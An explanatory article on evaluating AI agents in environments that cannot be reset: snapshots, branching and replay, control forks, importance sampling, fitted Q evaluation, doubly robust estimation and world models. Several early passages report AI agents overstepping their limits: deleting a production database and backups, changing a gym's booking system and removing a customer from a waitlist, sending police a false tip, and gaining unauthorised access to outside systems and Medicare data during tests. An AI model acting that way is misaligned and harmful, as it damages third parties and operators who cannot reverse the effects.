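# Counterfactual evaluation of agents in environments that cannot be reset, and learned world models as substitutes

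## What a reset gives an evaluator, and the questions left without one

Counterfactual evaluation estimates how an agent would perform if it acted differently from how it has acted so far. The agent, which may be a robot, a hospital treatment protocol or a language model that operates a computer, repeatedly observes its environment and picks an action. An evaluator who can reset the environment can compare two ways of acting fairly easily by running the agent each way from the same starting point. Patients, roads, live websites, production software and human users usually can't be reset. Substitutes include restoring part of the environment, estimating statistically from logs of past runs, reasoning backwards about a single episode and, increasingly, simulating the environment with a model that has learned from data how the environment responds.

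### One agent, two actions

Suppose an agent manages a company's live database and makes T decisions in a row, choosing each time to "write directly" or "check first". A direct write permanently corrupts the data with probability 0.1, while a check never corrupts it. A run succeeds if the data is uncorrupted at the end. This kind of danger is real. The Guardian reported in *Claude AI Agent’s Confession After Deleting a Firm’s Entire Database* (2026) that a coding agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's production database and its backups.

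An agent's policy is the rule, program or model it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. For a language model, the policy is the whole network together with its instructions. For the database agent, the policy can be described by a single number, the probability p of writing directly. The current policy has p = 0.2, and the developers' candidate replacement has p = 0.8.

Each run leaves a record of observations, actions and rewards in order, called a trajectory. The reward is a score, here 1 for a run that ends with clean data and 0 for any other. Average the total reward over all the runs a policy would produce if deployed, and the result is the policy value, J. With this scoring J is simply the success rate, and anyone can work it out. The chance of corruption at one step is 0.1 × p, so the data survive a step with probability 1 − 0.1p, and survive T independent steps with probability

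J = (1 − 0.1p)^T.

Over ten steps, the old policy succeeds with probability 0.98^10 = 0.817 and the candidate with probability 0.92^10 = 0.434, so a gap of six percentage points per step grows to thirty-eight. Over fifty steps, the probabilities would be 0.364 and 0.015.

The best policy in this example is obvious, because checking carries no penalty and is always safe. The hard part is estimating the candidate policy's value without running it on the database. Because the true value is known, the example can test any estimation method. Given only records of the old policy, the method should produce an estimate near 0.434.

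A reset returns an environment to its initial state or a chosen earlier one. Branching continues a run from the same intermediate state in two or more ways. Suppose the agent has made three decisions and now faces a fourth. The evaluator saves a full copy of the system, has the agent write directly, and records what happens. The evaluator then restores the copy and has the agent check instead. The contents of the tables, the load from other users and the three earlier decisions are identical in both branches, so any difference between them comes from the action or from chance.

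Repeating a trial reduces the effect of chance. The evaluator would learn little from a single trial of the direct write, because nine times out of ten nothing goes wrong. A hundred trials from the same saved state would produce about ten corruptions, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of three. The evaluator can compare whole policies in the same way. A hundred full runs of each, all from the same initial state, would show a difference in success rate of about 0.38 with a standard error of 0.06, which leaves no reasonable doubt about which policy is safer.

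Without a reset, the evaluator has to compare a write on Monday with a check on Tuesday, and traffic may have been lighter on Monday. If writes were riskier under heavy traffic, and the agent tended to write only when traffic was light, the logged writes would look safer than writes in general. A reset removes this problem and also undoes the damage from each failure, so damage doesn't accumulate over repeated trials.

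### Environments that do not go back

The most obvious obstacle to a reset is physical. A doctor who gives a litre of fluid to a patient in shock cannot take it out an hour later and try a drug that raises blood pressure instead. By then the patient has had the fluid and is an hour further into the illness. The doctor can give the drug to another patient, but that compares two people as well as two treatments.

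Human memory has much the same effect even when nothing physical has changed. An agent that handles complaints might offer an angry customer a $20 refund, which the customer refuses. The evaluator wants to know whether an apology would have worked better. Apologizing now would not test this properly, even with the agent's chat log deleted, because the customer still remembers refusing $20 and may reasonably expect the next offer to be $30.

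An evaluator cannot reset a live service that somebody else runs. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, noted the next day that the assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse it. This happened in ordinary use, not in a test, but an evaluator who wanted to replay the episode would face the same difficulty, because only the gym's operator could restore the list and other customers would have gone on booking in the meantime.

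Sometimes an evaluator can't reset an environment because they can't see all the state they would need to copy. When an agent books flights, for example, the evaluator can save the web page showing the fare, the cookies and every click. But the fare depends on the seats left and on pricing rules stored on the airline's servers, and loading the saved page an hour later restores neither. The two runs would start from different states even though the agent saw the same screen. Software that the evaluator owns is easier to reset because snapshots can restore much of its state.

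A test can also do harm by itself. During one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, as Loupia reported in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026). The episode took two months to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of such behaviour, among them the submission of a sensitive form on a real website, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. That description is fair for a single form, but it would be less so if an evaluator had repeated the run a hundred times to get an acceptably small standard error.

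A test can also reach the outside world by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

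The June 2026 breach of a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, belongs with these cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces it to an internal OpenAI agent that retrieved non-public data while researching medical spending, the task it had been given. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and wrote to the agency responsible on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the unauthorised access "during internal training and evaluation", so the run may have served to train a model rather than evaluate one, though this makes little difference to the agency whose portal was breached.

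Anthropic responded to its own cases by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This protects third parties, but it also means that Anthropic no longer tests agents built for the web on the live web.

### Three questions that a reset answers together

An evaluator who can reset the environment hardly needs to decide which question she wants to answer, because the same procedure answers nearly all of them. Without a reset, she has to choose among three questions that sound alike but require different data: how well a new policy would do on average, what a given action will do now, and what a different action would have done in a particular past episode.

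The average is the policy value J, which is 0.434 for the database candidate. The outcome of a particular run can't be inferred from it. If the evaluator cannot run the candidate, she needs logs of many runs under some other policy. The policy that produced the logs is called the behaviour policy, and the one whose value she wants is called the target policy. The logs should record the actions, the outcomes and preferably the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. They must also contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce, a condition known as coverage. Even when coverage holds in principle, the logs may contain very few of the relevant runs. For example, the candidate writes directly at least eight times in about two out of three ten-step runs, while the old policy does so in about one in 13,000.

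To predict what an action will do now, the evaluator has to consider one situation, with its own history, before anyone has acted. Suppose the agent is at its fourth decision with clean data, and the old policy will handle the remaining six steps. If the agent checks, the run will succeed with probability 0.98^6 = 0.886. If it writes, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.886 = 0.797. To estimate these probabilities from data, the evaluator needs outcomes from comparable situations in which agents took each action. She also has to rule out confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the choice and the result, as the traffic did on that quiet Monday. A randomised experiment rules out confounding by design because the action is chosen by chance, but she can seldom rule it out using logs from ordinary operation.

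The question about the past episode is the counterfactual in the narrow sense, because it concerns what would have happened in a run that did occur, under the same hidden conditions, if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent checked at step four last Tuesday and the run ended cleanly, and we want to know whether a direct write would have corrupted the data. The answer depends on how corruption happens. If it happens when another process is using the same table, which is the case one time in ten, then a write on Tuesday would either certainly have collided or certainly not have, depending on whether another process was using the table at that moment, which the log may not show. If instead each write carries its own independent 0.1 risk of an accident, whatever the other processes are doing, then there was no such fact to record, and a probability of 0.1 is the best answer anyone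 could give.

Both mechanisms produce the same success rate for every policy in the example, so an evaluator cannot distinguish them with a randomised experiment or any amount of logged actions and outcomes. She could distinguish them by repeating the write from a full copy of Tuesday's state, because the repeated writes would either all have the same result or fail about one time in ten. Without the copy, she needs the record of that episode, including its outcome, and either the hidden conditions or an assumption about the mechanism that she is prepared to defend.

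### A learned model between the agent and the world

If the agent may not act in the real environment, something else has to respond to its actions. One candidate is a world model, a learned model that predicts the next observation or state from the history and an action. The idea predates the current interest in it. Zidan, Pan and colleagues recount in their survey *World Models* (2026) that Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber later showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that such a model generated.

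Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, often use the term narrowly, for a learned transition function plus a reward predictor. Others mean any general-purpose simulator. Zidan and colleagues cover both with one expression,

p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t),

the probability that a model with learned parameters θ gives to the next state s, the next observation o and the reward r, once the agent takes action a in the current state. Where the true state is hidden, as on the airline's servers, the model has to infer a stand-in for it from everything observed and done so far.

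A rollout is a run that a policy produces by acting step by step, either in reality or inside a world model. For the database agent, the world model could be a single number, the chance that a write corrupts the data, estimated from the old policy's logs. An evaluator can use that number to simulate ten thousand runs of the candidate policy in about a second and count the successes, without touching the real database.

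*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), a position paper by Sherry Yang of New York University, makes the general case for working this way. Yang argues that agents became superhuman at games and competition mathematics because each attempt takes almost no time or money. In machine learning engineering, a single action, training a model, can take days, and in science, validation can take months. Delayed rewards also make learning harder, because the learner's policy has changed by the time a reward arrives, and the ratio that corrects for the mismatch grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of updates in between. Actions in computer use are faster and less expensive, but Yang includes them among the problem cases because an agent working in a live account could move somebody's money.

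Yang sees flaws in the usual ways around the problem. Agents that imitate expert demonstrations tend to fail in situations the experts never showed, and demonstrations are expensive to collect. Learning a policy directly from fixed logs is unstable in practice and usually tied to one task. Hand-coded simulators leave out much of what happens in real laboratories and kitchens. Yang proposes instead that agents do most of their acting inside a world model with three learned parts: the dynamics, the rewards, and the distribution of tasks that people actually bring. A fourth part might predict the cost of each action. Agents would then rarely act in the real world, and the data from when they do would improve both the model and the agents. The same model can in principle serve many policies, because they all act in the same world.

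Most of this argument is about training, but it includes the suggestion that a world model can serve as a low-resource proxy for evaluation before deployment, which would then come with better guarantees of safety and performance. "Guarantees" overstates what an average over simulated runs can provide, since that average is only as good as the model's predictions for the actions the new policy prefers. Averaging many rollouts gives an estimate of a policy's value, and starting them from the present history gives a forecast of what the next action would lead to. It is harder to estimate what would have happened last Tuesday under a different action, because an ordinary rollout samples new random events instead of reusing the ones that occurred that day.

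## Restarting and branching a real run

An evaluator doesn't need a world model for an agent that works entirely on a machine she can copy. Coding agents often work this way. They usually run inside a container (an isolated set of files and processes that shares the host computer's operating system) or a virtual machine (which imitates a whole computer). To branch a run at step 20, she can restore a snapshot of the machine from just before that step. If nobody saved one, she can start a fresh machine and re-execute the first 19 actions from the log.

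### Snapshots and re-execution

A snapshot has to include the memory of running programs as well as the files on disk. Suppose an agent edits a data file and loads it into an open Python session. If the evaluator then restores only the old file, the session still holds the new data, and the machine is in a state that never occurred in the run. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that two coding-agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset only the files. If a program has an open database connection, the database has to branch too, since otherwise the branches would interfere with each other's data (*Agentic Data Environments*, 2026).

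The speed of a restore limits how many branches an evaluator can run. Dong and colleagues timed several systems on agents that fix bugs by trying an action, backing up and trying another. Copying the files and re-executing earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore on average. Two existing systems that snapshot whole virtual machines, E2B and CubeSandbox, took about half a second to restore and about a second to save. DeltaBox restored in 1.86 milliseconds. It saves only what changes between steps (about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of file data) and keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's process ready to continue. A thousand restores would take about four hours by re-execution and two seconds with DeltaBox, but the agent would still need time to run each branch.

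*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to large programs by letting branches share each page of memory until one writes to it. This cut the time to clone a live session of a chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to about one second, without administrator rights or changes to the operating system.

Re-execution is slower but needs only the log. It assumes that the same commands have the same effects the second time, which the evaluator should check. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, repeat every recorded action and confirm that each observation matches byte for byte before they change anything. *ControlScope* (2026) describes a similar check that compares arguments, observations and final files, and adjusts for file timestamps.

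Repeating a run's language model calls may produce different text. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by restarting the agent system and feeding it the recorded model and tool replies until it reaches the branching step, after which everything runs live. The agents see exactly the same history up to that step as in the original run, but the evaluator must separately restore anything the tools had changed in the outside world.

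### What a restored copy leaves out

A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include the remote services the agent has used. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles some of these services by preparing an undo for each remote call. Before the agent changes a row in a remote database, Planarian saves the old row, and on a rollback it writes the old rows back in reverse order. It rejects any call it cannot undo. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added only 1–3% to completion time.

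Undoing a change is still weaker than branching, because two branches can't both use the remote service unless the service offers branches of its own, as some databases do. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the relevant data in the meantime. That assumption would fail for the Australian gym's booking system, which other customers also use.

Restarting or branching a run can repeat payments and messages. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money, crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The model generates a new reference number on the second attempt, so the bank accepts the repeated transfer as a new transaction. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveys guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. An evaluator who branched a hundred times from just before a real payment could make a hundred payments.

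Clocks also keep running, so an agent that planned around "the current time" without recording it will read a later time after a rollback, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) observes. Remote services may respond differently too. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's interface returned a "too many requests" error, though it had answered normally in the original run.

Even a local copy may be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of a benchmark in which tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program to eliminate variation from the model. Five copies restored from each of 24 saved states behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools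 failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference, as did rerunning from the start with the same random seed, the number that determines the stream.

Whether such a difference matters depends on the question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call an environment forkable if any fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of trajectories from the restored state as from the original:

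P(τ | ρ(σ(s)), a₁, …, a_h) = P(τ | s, a₁, …, a_h).

Here σ saves the state s, ρ restores it, τ is the resulting trajectory and h is the number of actions. This is enough to estimate an average, because it doesn't matter which calls fail as long as they fail equally often. To find out what would have happened in a particular run, such as last Tuesday's, the evaluator needs the same failures that occurred in that run. Saving the random stream reproduces them only while both branches draw from it in the same order. The five identical copies used the same random numbers, so they count as only one sample when estimating an average.

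Researchers often leave out tasks that they can't restore reliably. Li and colleagues trained only on 3,472 programming tasks that had passed a filter for determinism. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) branched desktop tasks by saving and resetting virtual machines, and found mismatches with the live state in under 1% of cases. They had excluded nine tasks that needed Google Drive credentials or ran into websites' bot detection. The low mismatch rate is therefore good evidence about desktop software, but little evidence about websites that block bots.

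### The control fork

Suppose the evaluator restores the machine perfectly, changes the agent's instructions, and the new branch ends differently. She still can't attribute the difference to the new instructions, because the agent might have behaved differently even with the old ones.

At temperature zero, a language model always picks its most probable next token, which should remove this problem but often doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a common reason. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference may change which one the model picks, and all later text then follows from a different token.

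Special software can make the result independent of the batch, but *CoRun* (2026) reports that such software can reduce the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that results can diverge even when each request runs alone, because reusing stored computation from an earlier request changes how much of the text the server processes at once. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control any of this.

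The variation can be large enough to change whether an agent succeeds. Luan and colleagues, running multi-agent systems at temperature zero, took 54 successful runs and reran each three times from the beginning. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. An evaluator who had added a harmless instruction before the reruns might have concluded that the instruction caused the failures.

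A control fork measures this variation. The evaluator restores the same state, changes nothing, and lets the agent continue. Canale and Soulis do this in a benchmark where one model tries to repair another's failed run by replacing a single action. They calculate the effect of replacing the original action a at step t with a new action a′ as

effect = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a),

where Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is 5. The second term is the success rate after the original action, replayed through the same machinery. Five continuations on each side give only a rough answer for a single run, with a standard error of up to 0.32, so the method is more informative when averaged over many runs. Canale and Soulis also discarded unstable runs, keeping only those in which at least four of five control continuations repeated the original outcome. Of 143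 candidates, 103 passed.

### Replaying a log when the agent has changed

Branching requires a live run for every alternative. Old logs can replace these runs when each task is a single question, because the question stays the same whichever model answers it. For example, a router is a program that saves money by sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Developers can record every model's answer to every question once, then score any router by looking up the answers of the models it would have chosen.

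An agent's choices affect what it sees next. Suppose the logged model opened file A at step six, and the tested model would have opened file B. The log doesn't show what the tested model would have seen in file B, and its later steps record how the logged model reacted to file A. An evaluator who inserts the tested model's output at step six and keeps the later steps is scoring a run that could not have happened.

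*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly such logs become invalid. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an agent must fix, and two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. In three of the six sweeps of 30 tasks, the smaller model started and the larger one took over. The other three reversed the order. Each of the 180 base runs had forks at 30% and 70% of its length. At each fork, Gonuguntla started a fresh container, re-executed the earlier actions and supplied the recorded history. The swap arm then continued with the other model, while the control arm continued with the same one. There were about 900 runs in all, at temperature zero.

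The study measured the accuracy of re-execution by comparing return codes, the numbers that indicate whether a command succeeded or failed. All but one of the 11,702 repeated actions gave the same code as before. This check is looser than a byte-for-byte comparison of the output, because two commands can return the same code and print different text. But the control arm went through the same reconstruction, so any remaining errors should have affected it too.

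The table gives the results after the fork. Action difference is the number of commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It ranges from 0 (identical continuations) to 1 (nothing in common). Replay validity is the share of the base run's remaining actions that the branch repeated before it first diverged.

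| Change of model and fork point | Action difference, control | Action difference, swap | Replay validity, control | Replay validity, swap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small to large, at 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large, at 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small, at 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small, at 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

After an early swap, only 3–8% of the logged steps still applied. About three quarters of early swaps diverged from the log at the first action. Later swaps were less disruptive, probably because more of the work was already done when the new model took over.

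After subtracting the controls, the swap to the small model added 0.66 to the difference between runs, and the swap to the large model added only 0.27, because the small model already differed from itself by 0.67. The raw scores were 0.90 and 0.94, which makes the swap to the large model look slightly more disruptive. The 0.27 may be an underestimate, since the scale stops at 1 and leaves little room above such a noisy control. Gonuguntla attributes the noise to the way the server ran the small model, which stored its numbers in FP8, a compressed 8-bit format. Over 90% of the small model's control forks diverged, compared with half of those for the large model, which used a different compression method.

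Swaps also changed the outcome in five branches. Three upgrades fixed an issue that the small model had failed to fix in the base run, and two downgrades failed to fix one that the large model had fixed. None of the 359 control branches changed outcome.

Gonuguntla then tested log replay by predicting the result of each switch from the new model's own logged run on the same task. The predictions matched the branched results 97–100% of the time, but almost every run failed, so always predicting failure would have done about as well. Replay missed all three real rescues, as always predicting failure would have, and also predicted two successes that didn't happen.

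The evidence that swaps change outcomes is limited, because only five outcomes changed, all in the swap arm, and the base models solved only 0–3% of their tasks. If a change were equally likely in either arm, all five would fall in the swap arm about one time in 32. But the five came from only three tasks, and forks of the same task tended to agree, so one in eight is a fairer figure. The study also doesn't show that replay would rank whole routers wrongly, and it can't separate the effect of model size from that of compression method. The evidence on actions is much stronger. Swaps changed actions more than controls did in all six sweeps and at both fork points, and a log is invalid after the agent departs from it, regardless of how well the agent fixes software.

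### Checking cheaper methods against branches

A branched run shows what the new policy did from a real state. If the restoration is sound, the average over many branches estimates the policy's success from that state without assumptions about how the environment works. Branches can therefore serve as ground truth for testing methods that take fewer resources. Gonuguntla suggests using them to check importance weighting, which adjusts logged results for how likely the new policy was to choose the logged actions. An evaluator could branch a small sample of runs, compare the method's estimates with the branch results, and decide whether to trust it on the rest.

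Branching every run takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues trained a coding agent by comparing each run with alternatives branched from up to four of its steps. This took 321 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, against 188 for the standard method with the same number of ordinary runs. When both methods had the same amount of time on the same hardware, the agent trained with branching still did better, solving 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks compared with 36.7% for the standard method.

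Branches can also show which part of a system needs improvement. Nguyen and colleagues studied agents that propose three actions, predict what each would do, and use a judge model to choose one. A poor choice might come from a bad prediction or from bad judgement. To separate the two, the researchers ran each candidate action in a restored virtual machine and gave the judge the real screenshots that followed. With a tutorial for each task, one mid-sized model succeeded 57.4% of the time without predictions and 57.5–58.0% with the real screenshots, depending on how many steps ahead they went. More accurate predictions would therefore have helped this agent very little. The judge often failed to recognise progress or a completed task even with the real screenshots.

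## Estimating a new policy's value from logged runs

When an evaluator can't branch runs, she usually has only the logs of an earlier policy. Estimating from those logs how well a different policy would do is called off-policy evaluation. The earliest methods use importance sampling, which gives a logged run more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce it, and less weight if it is less likely.

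### Reweighting the old runs

The probability of a run is a product of the environment's probabilities and the agent's. Let b be the behaviour policy, π the target policy, and h_t everything the agent has seen and done by the time of its decision at step t. The old policy produces a run τ with probability

P_b(τ) = P(o₁) · b(a₁|h₁) · P(o₂|h₁, a₁) · b(a₂|h₂) · …,

where o stands for observations and a for actions. For the target policy, π replaces b and everything else stays the same. If the evaluator divides one probability by the other, the environment's factors cancel, which leaves the importance weight:

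w(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_b(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|h_t) / b(a_t|h_t).

So she doesn't need to know how often a write corrupts the data, only how probable each policy made the logged actions. The ordinary estimator multiplies each run's total reward R by its weight and averages over the n logs:

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ_i w_i R_i.

This estimate is unbiased. Its average over all the sets of logs the old policy could have produced equals J, because P_b(τ) · w(τ) = P_π(τ) for every run. The only condition is coverage, which means b must give some probability to every action π might take. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) point out in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this usually rules out logs from a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation.

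In the database example, the candidate is four times as likely as the old policy to write (0.8 against 0.2) and a quarter as likely to check (0.2 against 0.8). Each write in a log therefore multiplies its weight by 4, and each check divides it by 4. Over two decisions this gives:

| Actions | Share of old runs | Share of candidate runs | Weight | Chance of success | Contribution to the estimate |
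|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two writes | 4% | 64% | 16 | 0.81 | 0.518 |
| One write, one check | 32% | 32% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.288 |
| Two checks | 64% | 4% | 1/16 | 1.00 | 0.040 |

The contributions add up to 0.846, which is 0.92², the candidate's true success rate over two decisions.

### Why long runs are a problem

The average weight is always 1. The variance depends on the average squared weight, which is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 3.25 for one decision. Because the decisions are independent, the average squared weight is multiplied by 3.25 with each additional decision, reaching about 10.6 after two decisions and 131,000 after ten.

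The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs of the target policy that would be as informative as the weighted logs. A common approximation divides the number of logs by the mean of the squared weights. This gives an effective sample size of about 950 for 10,000 logs of two decisions each, but less than 0.1 for 10,000 logs of ten decisions each.

The old policy rarely produces the kind of run that the candidate usually produces. A typical run under the old policy has two writes and eight checks, and a weight of 1/4,096. A run with eight writes has a weight of 4,096, but a set of 1,000 logs probably contains no such run. In about two-thirds of such sets, no successful run has more than six writes, and the estimates from those sets average 0.07. If a set includes a successful run with eight writes, that run alone adds 4.1 to the estimate, though a success rate cannot exceed 1. The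 estimates average out to the correct 0.434 over many sets of logs, but the evaluator has only one set.

Per-decision importance sampling, also called step-wise, reduces the variance by giving each reward only the ratios up to the step at which it arrives:

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t w_i,1:t · r_i,t.

An action can't change an earlier reward, so the ratios for later actions would only add noise. Dropping them doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as in the database example so far. But if the logs show when corruption happened, the evaluator could instead give every run one point at the start and take it away at the moment of corruption. The policy value stays the same, but a run that goes wrong at step three now needs only three ratios, and the variance per run falls from about 46,600 to 7,700.

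The self-normalised estimator, often called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logs:

Ĵ = Σ_i w_i R_i / Σ_i w_i.

The result can no longer go above 1, but a few runs may still determine it. Suppose that 1,000 logs include one run with seven writes and about the expected number with six or fewer. The run with seven writes has a weight of 256, about two-thirds of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on how that run ended. The effective sample size calculated from the observed weights, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 2. Even this is too high, because the formula can't account for high-weight runs that are missing from the logs. The average weight is a clearer sign of the problem here, since it should be close to 1 but is about 0.38.

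Self-normalising also biases the estimate. With a single log, the weight cancels and the estimate is that log's reward, so on average it equals the old policy's value. Thomas and Brunskill show that the expected estimate moves from the old policy's value towards the new one's as the number of logs grows. With few logs, the bias would pull the database candidate's estimate towards the old policy's 0.817, which would tend to make the candidate look safer than it is. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the version that normalises at each step as the most practical estimator in this family.

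### Fitted Q evaluation

A different approach avoids weights and learns from the logs how good each action is. Q(s, a) denotes the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the target policy. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a simple way to learn it, fitted Q evaluation. The evaluator breaks the logs into single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. She starts with an arbitrary function Q₀ and then repeats two operations. For every logged step she calculates a target,

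y = r + Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) · Q_{k−1}(s′, a′),

which adds the reward that followed to the previous round's estimate of what the new policy would go on to earn. (Papers usually multiply the second term by a discount factor slightly below 1.) Then she fits a new function Q_k that predicts y from s and a, using any ordinary regression method. After enough rounds she averages Q over the starting states and the new policy's first actions.

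In the database example, suppose the state records whether the data is clean and how many decisions remain. In the logs, runs with clean data and one decision left succeed 90% of the time after a write and always after a check. The candidate would therefore succeed from that state with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. In the next round, with two decisions left, a check has a value of 0.92 and a write has a value of 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828. After ten rounds, the value at the first decision is 0.92^10, or 0.434.

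A thousand old runs contain about 1,830 writes to clean data, which are enough to estimate J with a standard error of 0.026, even if no single log resembles a run of the candidate. With the same logs, ordinary importance sampling has a standard error of about 7.

The regression assumes that the state includes everything that affects the outcome. Suppose the risk of a write rises to 0.3 after three writes in a row, because a queue fills up, and the state doesn't include the queue. The old policy seldom writes three times in a row, so the average risk in its logs stays close to 0.1 and the estimate close to 0.43. The candidate would do much worse, because it writes in long streaks. Importance sampling would remain unbiased, since its weights depend on the whole history. Jiang and Li warn that this kind of bias is hard to quantify from data, so a regression can be badly wrong without the logs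 showing it.

Coverage still matters. If the old policy never wrote under heavy traffic, the regression must extrapolate to that case. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila and Krishnamurthy, 2026) derives error bounds for a related algorithm when the value model is linear in a set of features. The bounds depend on how well the logs cover those features and their changes from one step to the next. Confounding can bias this method and all the others here.

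### Weighting states

Importance sampling can also avoid the long product of ratios if the evaluator is willing to rely on the state. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) weight each logged step by how much more often the new policy would be in that state, multiplied by the ratio for that one action:

weight(s, a) = [d_π(s) / d_b(s)] · [π(a|s) / b(a|s)].

Here d_π(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s. The paper illustrates the gain with states arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise and the other usually anticlockwise, so the product of action ratios varies exponentially with the length of the run. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and each step needs only one action ratio.

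For runs of fixed length, the evaluator can use a separate state ratio at each step. At step ten of the database example, the data is still clean in 47% of the candidate's runs and 83% of the old policy's, so the ratio is 0.57. A write to clean data at that step has a weight of 0.57 × 4, or about 2.3. In ordinary importance sampling, the largest possible weight for ten decisions is 4^10, more than a million.

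The evaluator doesn't know d_π, because she has never run the new policy. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio from a balance condition. Under any policy that has settled into its long-run pattern, the flow into each state equals the time spent there. Correctly weighted logs should satisfy this for the new policy, so that for every state s′ the average of

w(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) − w(s′)

over the logged steps that lead into s′ is zero. Most states occur too rarely to check one at a time. The method therefore pits two functions against each other: one looks for groups of states where the balance fails, and the other adjusts the weights to remove the imbalance.

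Liu and colleagues tested this method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. On the taxi task, the method was almost as accurate as running the target policy directly. It also became more accurate as the runs got longer, while standard importance sampling became less accurate. It needs a state that captures everything relevant, logs that include the states the new policy would visit, and functions flexible enough to represent the ratio.

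### The doubly robust estimator

The weights need no model of the environment but are very noisy. A value model is much less noisy but may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator of Jiang and Li starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors. It works backwards from the last decision:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · [r_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)].

Q̂ is an estimated value function, for instance from fitted Q evaluation, and V̂(s) is its average over the new policy's actions. ρ_t is the single-step ratio π(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t), and V is zero after the run ends. The evaluator calculates V₁ for each log and averages the results.

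Suppose the action probabilities are right and the value model is nonsense. The old policy takes action a with probability b(a|s), so the average of ρQ̂ over its actions is

Σ_a b(a|s) · [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] · Q̂(s, a) = Σ_a π(a|s) · Q̂(s, a) = V̂(s).

The two model terms cancel on average, and what remains is per-decision importance sampling, which is unbiased.

If the value model is right but the ratios are wrong, r − Q̂ at the last decision is zero on average for every state and action, and multiplying it by a wrong ratio keeps the average at zero. V_T is therefore equal on average to the true value of the last state. This makes the bracket zero on average at the previous decision, and the same argument applies at each earlier decision back to the first.

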